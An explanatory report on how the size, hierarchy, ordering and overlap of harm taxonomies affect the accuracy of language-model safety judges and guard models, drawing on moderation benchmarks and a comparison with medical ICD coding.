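# How taxonomy size and hierarchy affect automated harm classification

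## Harm taxonomies, automated judges and medical codes

A harm taxonomy is a list of kinds of harmful content, each with a definition. Companies that run chatbots and social platforms use these taxonomies to classify prompts, model responses and user posts. One message may ask for help with fraud and another may threaten someone, but most break no rule. Some taxonomies are flat, with every category at the same level. Others are hierarchical, so that a broad group such as "violent and illegal activities" divides into narrower groups, which divide again.

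There is far too much text for people to read, so language models now do much of the sorting. A language model used this way is called a judge. It takes a text and a policy (the taxonomy and any accompanying instructions) and returns a verdict. A guard model is a judge trained for this task. Taxonomies range from a dozen categories to several hundred. Their size and shape often follow from regulations, product needs or the wish for detailed statistics, and may not suit the judge.

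### One call, from policy to verdict

The documentation of Triton AI, a service at the University of California San Diego, gives about the smallest complete example. Its policy contains one rule, against requests for credentials or secret keys, and the two permitted answers, one for a violation and one for none. A short program sends this policy and the message "Send me the production API key." to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight guard model from OpenAI. The correct answer is a record with a violation value of 1 and the category "secrets". The program uses the violation value to decide whether to block the message and the category to report why.

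Production prompts have the same parts and more text. In Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the template for the guard model Llama Guard 4 opens with a one-sentence task. It then lists 14 categories between a pair of tags, each as a bare name or with a one-paragraph definition, and puts the conversation between a second pair. Closing instructions limit the check to the last message from either the user or the assistant. The first line of output must read "safe" or "unsafe". If unsafe, a second line must list the codes of the violated categories, such as "S1,S2" for violent and non-violent crimes. The category list is part of the prompt text, so a developer can edit it without retraining the model.

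Those two lines record separate decisions, a binary verdict on whether the text violates any rule and a category verdict on which rule it violates. Software can easily separate the two. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a guard model with a switch to include or omit the category list alongside the safe-or-unsafe label. For Llama Guard 3, according to Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the probability of the first output token serves as the "unsafe" score, and an operator can set a threshold on it. The binary verdict is then complete before the model produces any category code. Developers may also weight the two verdicts unequally in training. In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) gave 80% of the reward to the binary verdict and 20% to the category, reasoning that moderation first needs the right answer to "safe or unsafe".

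A judge can correctly decide that content is harmful but assign it to the wrong category. If it files a phishing message under "privacy" instead of "non-violent crimes", the operator still blocks the message, but the error can affect which team reviews the case, what notice the user receives and what the monthly figures show. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) offers a 0 or 1 output for teams that care mostly about speed, and a format with a rule identifier such as "H2.f" for teams that track enforcement by rule. A change to the taxonomy could plausibly improve the harm decision without affecting the choice of category, or the reverse, so it matters which of them a study measured.

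Tasks also differ in how many categories a text can receive. A single-label task assigns each text exactly one, while a multi-label task can assign several, as in Llama Guard's "S1,S2". Either kind of task can take one model call per text or several. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used ten calls per post to reach a single-label answer. It applied a ten-label policy for the social network Bluesky with the guard model Shieldstral, which answers one yes-or-no question at a time, so each call contained the full policy and a question about one label. A post counted as safe if every score fell below 0.5, and otherwise it received the label with the highest score.

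### How large the lists are, and what the levels are for

Llama Guard's 14 categories put it near the small end of the range. Thirteen come from the hazard taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The fourteenth, abuse of code interpreters, applies to models that can run programs. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) presented an early version of the MLCommons list that already had 13 categories, though only 7 of them had tests. The list is formally flat, but its definitions contain an informal second level. The entry for non-violent crimes lists financial, property, drug, weapons and cyber crimes, with examples of each.

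Many other harm taxonomies exist. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) audited the category definitions of 17 safety taxonomies, including Llama Guard's and OpenAI's. Mid-sized taxonomies often have around 30 categories in a handful of groups. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, has 28 categories in 9 groups, and *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted that taxonomy to 29 categories in 9 groups.

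The larger taxonomies have more levels and use them for different purposes. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiagSafe, a benchmark that tests how safely language models answer. Its taxonomy has 11 categories at the top, 34 below them and 84 labels at the bottom. Each label has a written specification that includes a definition, the principles behind it, the dangerous behaviours that violate it and the safe ones that do not. A language model used these specifications to write the test prompts and a scoring rubric for each prompt. The two upper levels are for reporting results, and the subgroups can show differences that the broader groups hide. Among three models with overall unsafe rates between 18.6% and 20.9%, the rates for the crime and violence group differed by 0.3 percentage points, while those for its animal welfare subgroup differed by 8.3. The DiagSafe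 judge receives the rubric for each prompt and answers yes-or-no questions about the response, without ever picking one of the 84 labels.

SingGuard, a guard model from Ant Group, has 8 primary dimensions, 27 secondary categories and more than 80 fine-grained risk types. One of the 8 dimensions is "benign", so the top level has seven harms. The default prompt that Bai and colleagues print for the judge lists only those seven, with a sentence on each, plus "Safe". The team used the finer types to create data. They attached keywords to the types, used the keywords to find or generate examples, and added more where a type had too few.

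*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for guard models, is at the top of the range, with more than 400 risk categories and more than 1,000 rules extracted from over 150 policy documents. A category covers a broad type of risk, such as terrorism and extremism, and each rule under it forbids something specific. The team generated unsafe examples for each rule, so a tester can trace a failure to the rule behind it. The 400 categories are spread over eight domains, from social media to law, an average of about 50 per domain.

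The largest published category counts mostly reflect how finely the test data is divided. Automated judges usually choose from a much shorter list, so a benchmark with 84 or 400 categories is not by itself evidence that any judge can choose among that many.

### Scoring a judge

Precision is the share of a judge's flags that are right, and recall is the share of real violations that it flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which equals twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false flags and the misses. For the binary verdict, the false positive rate is also useful. It is the share of harmless texts that the judge flags. Kang and colleagues scored 19 guard models on recall, false positive rate and F1.

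A single F1 for several categories can be calculated in two ways. Micro-F1 pools the counts from all categories before calculating F1, so common categories dominate. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of each category with equal weight. The invented counts below are for a judge that does well on two common categories and never flags a rare one.

| Category | Real violations | Correct flags | False flags | Misses | F1 |
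|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 600 | 540 | 60 | 60 | 0.90 |
| Hate | 380 | 342 | 38 | 38 | 0.90 |
| Radiological weapons | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.00 |
| Pooled counts (micro-F1) | 1,000 | 882 | 98 | 118 | 0.89 |
| Average of the three F1 scores (macro-F1) | | | | | 0.60 |

Suppose the developer repairs the fault, and the judge now catches 18 of the 20 weapons cases with 2 false flags. Micro-F1 rises only from 0.89 to 0.90, while macro-F1 rises from 0.60 to 0.90. Someone looking only at micro-F1 would hardly notice that the judge had been failing to detect an entire category. But macro-F1 gives a category with 20 cases as much weight as one with 600, so a few lucky or unlucky verdicts in the smaller category can move the average.

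Exact match is stricter than either, because a case counts as correct only if its whole set of labels is right. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each of ten policies, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right on only about 60% of texts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model matched the correct labels for all the supplied policies on 46.3% of test inputs, although it scored F1 of 82.9% and 79.3% on two public moderation datasets. Those datasets also used different texts and policies, so the stricter metric may not explain the whole gap.

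### Medical coding as the comparison case

Hospitals have a similar classification problem, with a much longer list of labels. After a patient's stay, a trained coder reads the clinical notes and translates the diagnoses into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for billing and statistics. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) puts the time for an inpatient case at about 30 minutes. The US version, ICD-10-CM, has over 70,000 codes. The task is multi-label, and the order of the codes sometimes matters. For example, the code for Alzheimer's disease goes before the code for dementia.

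ICD is a tree, and each code shows its position in the tree. In A22.7, the letter A indicates a chapter, 22 a category within it, and the digit after the point a more specific condition. Coders must assign the most specific code that fits. Finding it by working down from the top is hard because related conditions can be far apart in the tree. The word "sepsis" occurs 39 times across several chapters, with sepsis from anthrax under A22.7 and sepsis after a medical procedure under T81.44. Coders therefore begin with an alphabetical index, which lists terms with their contexts and gives candidate codes, and then check the candidates against the tree and 115 pages of official guidelines.

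Most research on automating this work uses MIMIC, an open-access database of clinical notes from a Boston hospital and the codes the hospital assigned to them. The notes can be as long as 8,500 tokens (words or pieces of words). Motzfeldt and colleagues say that MIMIC's codes cover about a tenth of the 70,000 in ICD-10-CM, and that many studies report results for only the 50 most frequent codes. Researchers have also questioned whether the hospital's codes should be treated as the correct answers. MDACE, a smaller dataset built on MIMIC charts, partly addresses this concern with 4,000 human-checked annotations that link each code to the passage that justifies it.

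The choice of metric matters on real charts, as it does in the invented table. On MDACE, with about 1,000 candidate codes, a classifier trained on hospital data reached a micro-F1 of 0.48, and the best version of the language-model system by Motzfeldt and colleagues reached 0.43. On macro-F1, the language-model system scored higher, with 0.28 against the classifier's 0.25. Each system got the complete set of codes right in only 2% of cases.

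Medical coding has a long list of codes, a real hierarchy and a long tail of categories with very few examples each. Its lessons for harm classification are limited because medical codes record facts about a patient, whereas the owner of a harm policy can change the boundaries of its categories.

### What "reliable" means, and the two questions

A reliable judge has to be correct, which in practice means that it agrees with careful human labels. In a study by Li and colleagues, three experts independently marked 236 model responses as safe or unsafe, each using the relevant label specification, and all three agreed on 97.88% of them. The experts already knew each response's category, so this result doesn't show that people would agree as well on which of 84 categories a text belongs to.

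A reliable judge should also give the same verdict when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the categories. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested a similar property by varying the policy. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as it should. But moving an exception to another place in the policy, with no change in meaning, still flipped 6% to 9%. Overall accuracy can hide such errors because verdicts that flip from wrong to right offset those that flip from right to wrong.

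Last, the judge must perform as well on rare categories as on common ones, which macro-F1 measures better than micro-F1. Some of the rarest harms are also among the most serious, so a judge whose average score is high because it does well on fraud and insults may fail on the categories where a miss does the most damage.

Two design choices, hierarchy and pruning, might make judges more reliable in this sense. With a hierarchy, the judge can classify top-down, choosing a broad group and then a category within it, instead of choosing among all categories in one step (flat classification). The second step is easier because the list is shorter, but if the judge chooses the wrong group, it can no longer reach the right category. With pruning, a retrieval step selects the k categories most likely to apply, and the judge sees only this shortlist. Its performance is limited by recall at k, the share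 of correct labels that appear among the k retrieved candidates, because it cannot choose a category that isn't on the shortlist. Either design helps on balance only if the shorter list prevents more errors than the missing categories cause.

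## What a longer list of categories does to a judge

Each category added to a harm policy gives the judge one more definition to check against every text it reads, including the many that have nothing to do with that category. The cleanest measurements of this added difficulty come from tests outside moderation that keep the question the same and change only the number of options.

### From 5 options to 640

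In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with between 5 and 160 options, only one of them correct. They drew 200 questions from each of several datasets. For one dataset, based on MIMIC hospital records, the models had to choose the patient's diagnosis. For another, HotpotQA, they had to choose the passage that helps to answer a question.

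Accuracy fell on every dataset as the list grew. Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model, got 85% of the MIMIC questions right with 5 options and 9% with 160. The team then extended this test to 640 options and added GPT-5.4, a much stronger model from OpenAI. Its accuracy fell less, from 98.5% with 5 options to 77.5% with 160, 68.0% with 320 and 49.0% with 640. Guessing would be right 20% of the time with 5 options and 0.2% with 640, so 49% is still far better than chance. The open-weight models scored between 0% and about 9% with 640 options.

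The size of the drop depends heavily on the model and the task. When the team repeated the HotpotQA test with 1,000 questions, Phi-4-mini dropped 59 points as the list grew from 5 to 160 options, while Qwen3-30B dropped only 8. The newest model in the study is GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has released others since. These results therefore don't give a fixed drop per added category, so a safety team would have to measure its own judge on lists of different lengths.

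Lin and colleagues had two small models write out their reasoning, criticise their own first answers or compare the options in pairs. Some of these methods raised accuracy, but it still fell substantially as the list grew.

Every question in these tests had a right answer among the options, whereas most texts on a platform break no rule, and a moderation judge has to recognise when a text breaks none. Judges today also use fairly short lists, often of 14 to 30 categories, so the losses from length should be well below those at 160.

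### Why accuracy falls

A longer list also makes a longer prompt, and language models tend to do worse with long prompts. To separate the effect of prompt length from that of extra options, Lin and colleagues kept the options fixed and padded the prompt with up to 7,520 tokens of uninformative text. On HotpotQA, the longest padding did not lower the scores of any of the three models. On MIMIC, it lowered their scores by 3 to 8.5 points, far less than the 76 points that Phi-4-mini lost when it was given extra options.

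This control is incomplete, because 160 options on those two datasets take up roughly 14,000 to 19,000 tokens, about twice the longest padding. Another dataset, on classifying scientific papers, helps to address this. Its options average about nine tokens each, so 160 of them add only about 1,400 tokens, and accuracy still fell. Shortening the definitions in a long harm taxonomy would therefore probably recover only part of the loss.

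The team then looked at the model's score for each option, which is the log-probability that the model will output that option's number. The margin is the right option's score minus that of the highest-scoring wrong option, so the model answers correctly when the margin is positive. The average margin shrank as the list grew, and at 160 options it was below zero for two of three models on HotpotQA.

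The margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong one can shrink because a longer list contains a more plausible wrong answer, or because the right answer itself loses probability. The second effect was larger. For one of the models, the average probability of the right option fell from 0.88 with 5 options to 0.44 with 160, while that of the strongest wrong option rose from 0.11 to 0.22. The other 158 options shared the remaining third. Because probabilities must add up to one, many individually implausible options can together lower the probability of the right one. If an operator tunes a cut-off for category probabilities on a short list, it may therefore be too high for a longer one.

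The models also chose options near the start of the list too often. Lin and colleagues spread the right answers evenly through the list, so about 20% of a model's choices should come from each fifth of it. On MIMIC with 160 options, Llama-3.1-8B took 81% of its choices from the first fifth, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%. When the team numbered the options in reverse, the models still favoured those that came first, so a bias towards small numbers doesn't explain the pattern.

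In a further experiment, the team took a list without the right answer and noted which wrong option the model scored highest. They then inserted the right answer at different positions, changing nothing else. The later they inserted it, the lower its probability and the more often the model still chose the original wrong option. Stronger models sometimes did slightly better when the right answer was at the very end of the list. The experiments don't establish the cause. The model's attention to different parts of the prompt doesn't explain this well, because Phi-4-mini gave more attention to later options and still chose early ones.

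These tests didn't involve harm categories, but if harm judges behave the same way, they will miss the categories at the bottom of a long policy most often. Placing the most serious harms near the top would be an easy precaution.

### Small groups and shuffled orders

Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, a knockout tournament, a program splits the options into small groups, has the model pick the best option in each, and repeats the process with the winners until one remains. With groups of five, 160 options need 32 calls in the first round, then 7, 2 and 1 in later rounds, matching the 42 calls per question the team reports.

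The other remedy shows the model the whole list several times, in different orders, and the model picks one option each time. If the picks agree, that option is the answer, and if they differ, a final call chooses among them. This took 5.76 calls per question on average.

The paper's summary reports that each remedy adds roughly 20 points at 160 options, on both HotpotQA and MIMIC. In the detailed HotpotQA results for Llama-3.1-8B, a single call got 57.5% right, the tournament 71.0% and shuffling 76.5%, gains of 13.5 and 19 points. But when shuffling was repeated with five random seeds on the same dataset, model and list length, its average accuracy was 54.4%. That is below the single call, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two results, so the evidence for the tournament is stronger than the evidence for shuffling.

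One weakness of the tournament is that it can't recover an option that loses in an early round, and the right answer reached the final round less often as the list grew. Groups of 10 or 20 worked better than smaller ones. They also need fewer calls. With groups of 20, it takes 9 calls to narrow 160 options to one.

The tournament helped by comparing fewer options at a time, and the shuffling method helped by varying their order. The tournament divided the options by number rather than by meaning, and the shuffling method used no groups, so neither result shows whether grouping related categories in a hierarchy would help.

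### Several policies in one prompt

Many harm judges can return more than one category, or none, so each added policy gives the judge another yes-or-no decision as well as another category to choose among. OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss-safeguard reports that additional policies lead to "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy" and recommends experimenting with adding and removing them. Early testing put the best policy length at 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can still give reasonable output with a policy of about 10,000. For a long policy with several categories, the guide suggests compressing each category to between 300 and 600 tokens, including definitions and one or two examples each of content that violates the policy and content that doesn't. Ten categories of that size would take 3,000 to 6,000 tokens, far more than the recommended length for one policy but well below 10,000.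 The guide gives no figures for performance at lengths in that range.

OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard models with several policies in one prompt and scored them by exact match, which counts an input as correct only if the model gets every policy right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. GPT-5-thinking, a larger general model, scored 43.2%. An internal OpenAI model called Safety Reasoner scored highest, at 52.2%, and the two gpt-oss models without the safety training scored lowest, at about 32%.

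Exact match falls with every added decision, so these low numbers can occur even when accuracy on each policy is high. If errors are independent, an accuracy of *p* on each of *m* policies gives an exact match of *p* to the power *m*, so ten policies at 92.6% each give about 46%. The table shows the accuracy per policy that would produce the 46.3% exact match for policy sets of different sizes.

| Policies in the prompt | Accuracy on each policy that would give 46.3% exact match |
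|---|---|
| 5 | 85.7% |
| 10 | 92.6% |
| 20 | 96.2% |
| 40 | 98.1% |

The same arithmetic magnifies differences between models. With ten policies, the range of 32.5% to 52.2% in OpenAI's results would correspond to 89.4% to 93.7% accuracy on single decisions.

In practice, errors on different policies are unlikely to be independent, because a confusing text can cause the judge to make mistakes on several at once. With ten policies, an exact match of 46.3% is compatible with an average accuracy per policy anywhere from 46.3%, if the judge gets every policy wrong on each failed text, to 94.6%, if it gets only one wrong. Even a high average may not mean that the judge is good at detecting violations, because if 5% of texts violate each policy, a judge that never flags anything is 95% accurate on every policy.

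OpenAI doesn't publish the number of policies in the test, the accuracy on each, or how either score changes as policies are added, so the 46.3% can't show how much an extra policy worsens the judge's performance. Exact match would fall with every addition even if the judge made all its earlier decisions as well as before.

Two public test sets come closer to answering the question. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduced DynaBench, a benchmark of conversations in which a company's chatbot either follows or breaks its instructions. Its rules cover business matters such as discounts as well as sensitive topics. The test policies contain 1 to 91 rules, with a median of 10. Qwen3, an open-weight model, was less accurate on policies with more than 40 rules than on those with a single rule.

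Hoover and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they labelled their training data. They had GPT-4o check each conversation against one rule at a time, reasoning that general-purpose models judge best that way, and then combined the answers. Human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels in a deliberately hard sample of 743 conversations. Combining single-rule decisions therefore produced labels good enough to train and test judges that read the whole policy at once.

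*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could detect a policy violation and name the exact rules broken, using policies of 1 to 100 rules. The test set has 1,000 cases, mostly records of what an AI agent did with its tools, and half of them violate the policy. GPT-5.2 correctly judged whether there was a violation in 76.1% of cases but named the exact set of violated rules in only 52.7%. It erred mainly by flagging too much. It caught 93.8% of the violating cases, but fewer than half of the rules it cited had been broken.

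Training can make up much of this difference. Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter guard model on 10,939 similar examples, and it reached 89.5% on the binary verdict and 77.1% on exact match. On policies with 51 to 100 rules, its scores were almost the same, at 88.4% and 77.2%. The short and long policy groups contain different cases, so this isn't a controlled test of length, but it shows that a judge can handle a list of that size.

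The trained model's advantage didn't carry over to DynaBench, where it got 76.8% of binary verdicts right and GPT-5.2 got 83.1%. GPT-5.2's exact match was 82.9%, nearly as high as its binary accuracy. A long policy doesn't always make exact match much lower than binary accuracy. The gap depends on how many of the listed rules could plausibly apply to the case, which depends partly on how much the categories overlap.

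### The order of rules and labels

If early options have an advantage, reordering a policy's rules should change a judge's verdicts. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* with four judges, keeping the wording of every rule the same. The results below show each judge's accuracy and how consistent its verdicts on the same case were across orderings.

| Judge | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Consistency of verdicts |
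|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |

DynaGuard-8B, the guard model that Hoover and colleagues trained on long policies, lost the most accuracy when the order changed. GuardReasoner-3B gained accuracy, so the original order has no special merit. Reasoning made Qwen3-4B more consistent but didn't eliminate the flips.

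Li and colleagues also took each violated policy and deleted only the rule that the text broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B switched to "safe" in 36% of these cases, while Qwen3-4B switched in 64% without reasoning and 82% with it. A judge that flags a text whether or not the relevant rule is present isn't relying much on the list, so shortening or rearranging the policy may have little effect on its binary verdicts.

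Stronger models are also sensitive to order. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, asked ten frontier models to rate film reviews on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. They then reversed the scale, so that 1 meant very positive, and changed the labelled examples in the prompt to match. The reversal changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of each model's ratings, and GPT-5.4 was the most stable. Some of these changes could be random, so the team repeated the test with random sampling on and compared the results with those from running an identical prompt twice. For six of the ten models, reversing the scale changed significantly more ratings than rerunning the same prompt did.

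Film ratings aren't harm categories, but some harm policies also use ordered levels. The sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide, for instance, ranges from non-spam through likely and high-risk spam to malicious spam. A judge applying such a scale may have the same weakness.

Wang and colleagues also looked for ways to reduce the order effect, using a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, as their baseline. Of the eight factors they varied, only using fewer rating levels consistently improved both accuracy and stability. Going from five levels to three raised accuracy by 25 points and lowered the share of ratings that changed with label order by 16 points. Some of the accuracy gain arises because a guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer levels. Two published methods for correcting a model's label preferences, PriDe and Contextual Calibration, didn't reduce the order effect.

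### Several labels in one answer

*Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) examined the probabilities behind answers that list several labels, the same form as a guard model's "S1,S2". It found that the models don't produce these answers by weighing all the categories and selecting the ones that apply. The paper used Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on tasks such as listing the emotions in a tweet.

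A language model writes its answer one token at a time, assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens at each step. When writing the first label, the larger or further-trained models typically gave it nearly all the probability, even if they then wrote a second. The second most probable label at that step was a poor predictor of the second label written. On the tweets, the two differed between 48% and 69% of the time, depending on the model. The probabilities were also a poor predictor of whether the model would stop or add another label. In effect, the models made a series of single-label choices, each influenced by the labels already written.

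The models' first label was right more often than their second, so a judge's secondary categories deserve less trust than its main one. The models also gave several labels more often when more of the examples in the prompt had several. A policy whose examples each show a single violation may therefore lead the judge to report only one. The study covers only the Llama 3 family, and most of its tasks are subjective, but the findings may also apply to Llama Guard because it too writes its category codes one after another.

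If the judge misses a second category, the binary verdict doesn't change. But if a message contains both a threat and a fraud attempt and the judge reports only the fraud, the team that handles threats may never see the message.

### One call for everything, or one call per policy

Asking about each policy separately avoids most of these problems, because no policy comes last in a list and no earlier label can influence a later one. But the evidence on accuracy is mixed. Ma and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to compare a single answer listing all the labels that apply with a separate question for each label. Separate questions raised F1 from 0.39 to 0.43 on a dataset of emotions, but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.51 on one of moral judgements.

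Newer models show little difference in accuracy between judging all the criteria at once and judging them one at a time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three inexpensive 2026 models mark essays, chatbot replies and students' chemistry answers against written criteria, once with the whole list in a single call and once with a separate call for each criterion. Accuracy changed significantly in only 2 of 27 comparisons. The criteria measured quality rather than harm, and the lists were far shorter than 100 rules. Still, the result suggests that separate calls may not be worth the trouble for a short policy and a recent model.

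Separate calls also raise the false-positive rate of the binary verdict, because a text counts as unsafe if any call flags it. If each call wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and the errors are independent, ten calls will wrongly flag 9.6% of them and forty will flag 33%. An operator who splits a policy into separate questions would need a stricter threshold for each one.

The extra cost of separate calls depends mainly on the length of the text. A single call sends the text once along with all the policies, while separate calls send it again with each policy. With ten policies of 500 tokens each, a 100-token post needs 5,100 input tokens in a single call and 6,000 in ten separate calls, an increase of 18%. A 5,000-token conversation needs 10,000 input tokens in a single call and 55,000 in ten. The method described earlier for Bluesky posts, which repeats the full policy in each of its ten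 calls, multiplies the input by ten whatever the length of the post. Each call may also produce its own reasoning, which adds to the cost.

In practice, judging criteria one at a time instead of together can increase cost only modestly. Rao and Callison-Burch found that it cost 1.82 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna and 1.56 times as much with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

A middle course is to use a decision model, such as TypeSafe's Jev, which reads the text once and returns a separate probability for each question, with no written explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev with language models that judged one criterion at a time and cost 29 to 325 times as much. Jev was significantly less accurate in 4 of the 27 comparisons and significantly more accurate in another 4. On the long safety policies that Feng and colleagues used, Jev scored 82.4% on the binary verdict and 57.6% on exact match,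 beating GPT-5.2 on both. But only 40% of the rules it flagged were real violations, a slightly lower share than for GPT-5.2, so answering each question separately still produced too many false flags.

OpenAI saves money by filtering texts before they reach the judge. Small classifiers, tuned to miss as little as possible, pick out the texts that might involve a priority risk, and only those go to the judge, a slower reasoning model. The judge reads fewer texts, but its list of policies is just as long.

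## How finely to divide harms, and where categories overlap

Splitting a harm category in two makes the policy longer, which by itself lowers accuracy. It also requires the judge to distinguish texts that it could previously treat the same. Overlap between categories is a separate problem, which the policy's owner can address by choosing where to draw the boundaries.

In 2023, Kirk, Yin and colleagues ran EDOS, a task on online sexism, at SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing contests. Entrants first decided whether a post was sexist, then placed sexist posts in one of four categories, such as threats or derogation, and finally in one of 11 narrower types. The best macro-F1 scores were about 0.87 with two classes, 0.73 with four and 0.56 with 11. The finer levels had more classes, which were more alike and had fewer training examples each. The two finer levels also left out non-sexist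 posts. The scores alone can't show which of these differences made the task harder.

### One toxic class or nine

*Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents TACOS, a taxonomy that sorts users' questions to a patient chatbot into 21 classes. Some of its distinctions are narrow because a single classification is designed to determine both whether the chatbot may answer and what outside information it needs. The chatbot can answer "What is metformin?" from a drug database, but it also needs the patient's history to answer "Can I take metformin during pregnancy?"

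The team wanted a single class for hate speech because the chatbot blocks all of it, regardless of the target. To test that choice, they trained five versions of BERT, a small language model that learns to classify text from labelled examples. One training set had 20 TACOS classes plus one toxic class. The other had the same 20 classes plus nine toxic classes, divided mostly by target. To score all the models on the same 21 classes, the team merged the nine toxic classes into one.

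| Model | Accuracy, one toxic class | Accuracy, nine toxic classes | Toxic queries caught, one class | Toxic queries caught, nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m-BERT | 79.5% | 75.5% | 82.4% | 91.2% |
| Ko-BERT | 85.7% | 77.4% | 90.7% | 93.4% |
| Kr-BERT | 85.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 95.1% |
| Klue-BERT | 88.5% | 83.8% | 93.4% | 97.8% |
| Km-BERT | 85.9% | 83.6% | 90.7% | 98.9% |

Splitting the toxic class improved every model's detection of toxicity but lowered its overall accuracy. Accuracy fell in the other 20 classes, where Klue-BERT dropped from 86.2% to 77.4%. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 182 toxic and 398 other queries, although the team describes one with 100 queries per class. With that 182/398 split, Klue-BERT detected 8 more toxic queries but classified 35 fewer of the others correctly.

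However, the two training sets also differed in their share of toxic examples. The team took 100 examples for each class, so the split version had 900 toxic examples out of 2,900, and the merged version had 100 out of 2,100. A classifier trained on 31% toxic text will probably predict toxicity more often than one trained on 5%. That alone could raise toxic detection and cause more errors elsewhere. A third version, with all 900 examples under a single toxic label, would have separated the effect of the labels from the effect of the extra toxic examples, but the team didn't report one.

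The result is therefore weaker evidence against fine categories than it first appears. It also applies more to guard models trained on labelled data than to judges given a policy, because a BERT classifier is not given the category definitions.

Seo and colleagues also compared 8 classes with 21, this time partly controlling for the amount of data. The 8 classes covered patients seeking information and had 200 training examples each. Klue-BERT's accuracy was 77.2% on those 8 classes, 75.0% on all 21 with 200 examples each, and 66.8% on all 21 when the total stayed at 1,600 examples, or about 75 per class. Across the five models, going from 8 to 21 classes lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 6.0 points when each class kept its 200 examples, and by 6.9 to 21.8 points when the total stayed fixed.

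Much of the accuracy loss thus came from spreading the same data over more classes. Macro-F1 fell by 7.4 to 13.6 points even with 200 examples per class, so the extra data didn't help all classes equally. The 8-class and 21-class scores also come from different test queries, and the 13 added classes may be easier or harder than the original 8.

The team also compared a balanced training set, with 500 examples of each class, with one of the same size that kept the natural, skewed proportions. Accuracy and macro-F1 were about the same for both, though the team had expected the balanced set to do better. The skewed set did better on a measure of how well a model's scores rank the right examples above the wrong ones. Doubling the skewed set to 21,000 examples improved every measure.

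Skewed training data may have helped Klue-BERT distinguish medical inquiries from irrelevant requests, two of the most common classes, because it contained more examples of this easily confused pair. When trained on balanced data, the model mistook 3 of 19 irrelevant requests for medical inquiries. It mistook one with skewed data and none with twice as much skewed data. The counts are tiny, but they suggest that it helps to collect extra examples where two categories overlap, even if that leaves the training set unbalanced.

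### A category that overlaps with everything

Some categories are hard to separate from one similar category, while a vague category can overlap with every other category on the list. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested this with 5,000 Bangla comments, each with one of six labels: offensive, sexual harassment, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful. They deliberately chose overlapping labels to see whether models would confuse them. One comment calls for a man to be beaten with shoes and thrown out of a sports body. The correct label is "violence", but "offensive" and "harmful" also describe it, and the task allows only one label.

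Hasan and colleagues took the smallest model from each of six families and shortened the list in steps from six labels to two. Scores generally rose, and they report that dropping "offensive" gave the largest gain. Their detailed results begin at five labels. With the model told to label as a politician, DeepSeek R1 8B rose from an F1 of 68% with five labels to 99% with two. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B rose from 94% to 99%. But Llama 3.2 3B fell from 90% to 87% when the list went from five labels to four, then rose to 97% with two.

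The biggest change is between six labels and five. In the main experiment, which used all six labels and the same "politician" instruction, these six models scored between 23% and 42%. With five labels, they scored between 68% and 95%. This jump fits the authors' explanation if "offensive" was the first label removed, but the detailed results don't show which label was removed at each step. The authors also don't explain what they did with comments whose correct label had been removed. If they left those comments out, that could have made the test easier for reasons unrelated to confusion between labels. Guessing is also easier with fewer labels.

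The direction of the result is believable, but its size doesn't reliably predict how much another policy would gain. A policy that needs a general category can reduce the problem by setting an order of precedence, such as using "offensive" only when no more specific category applies.

A broad category is less likely to hide other harms if the judge can choose several labels. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava et al., 2026) sorted Reddit posts about AI harms into a taxonomy that includes "User Frustration and Dissatisfaction". That category applied to 45% of posts, often because people describing some other harm were also frustrated. Because a post could have several labels, the model could record both the frustration and the other harm.

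### Rules that the label name leaves out

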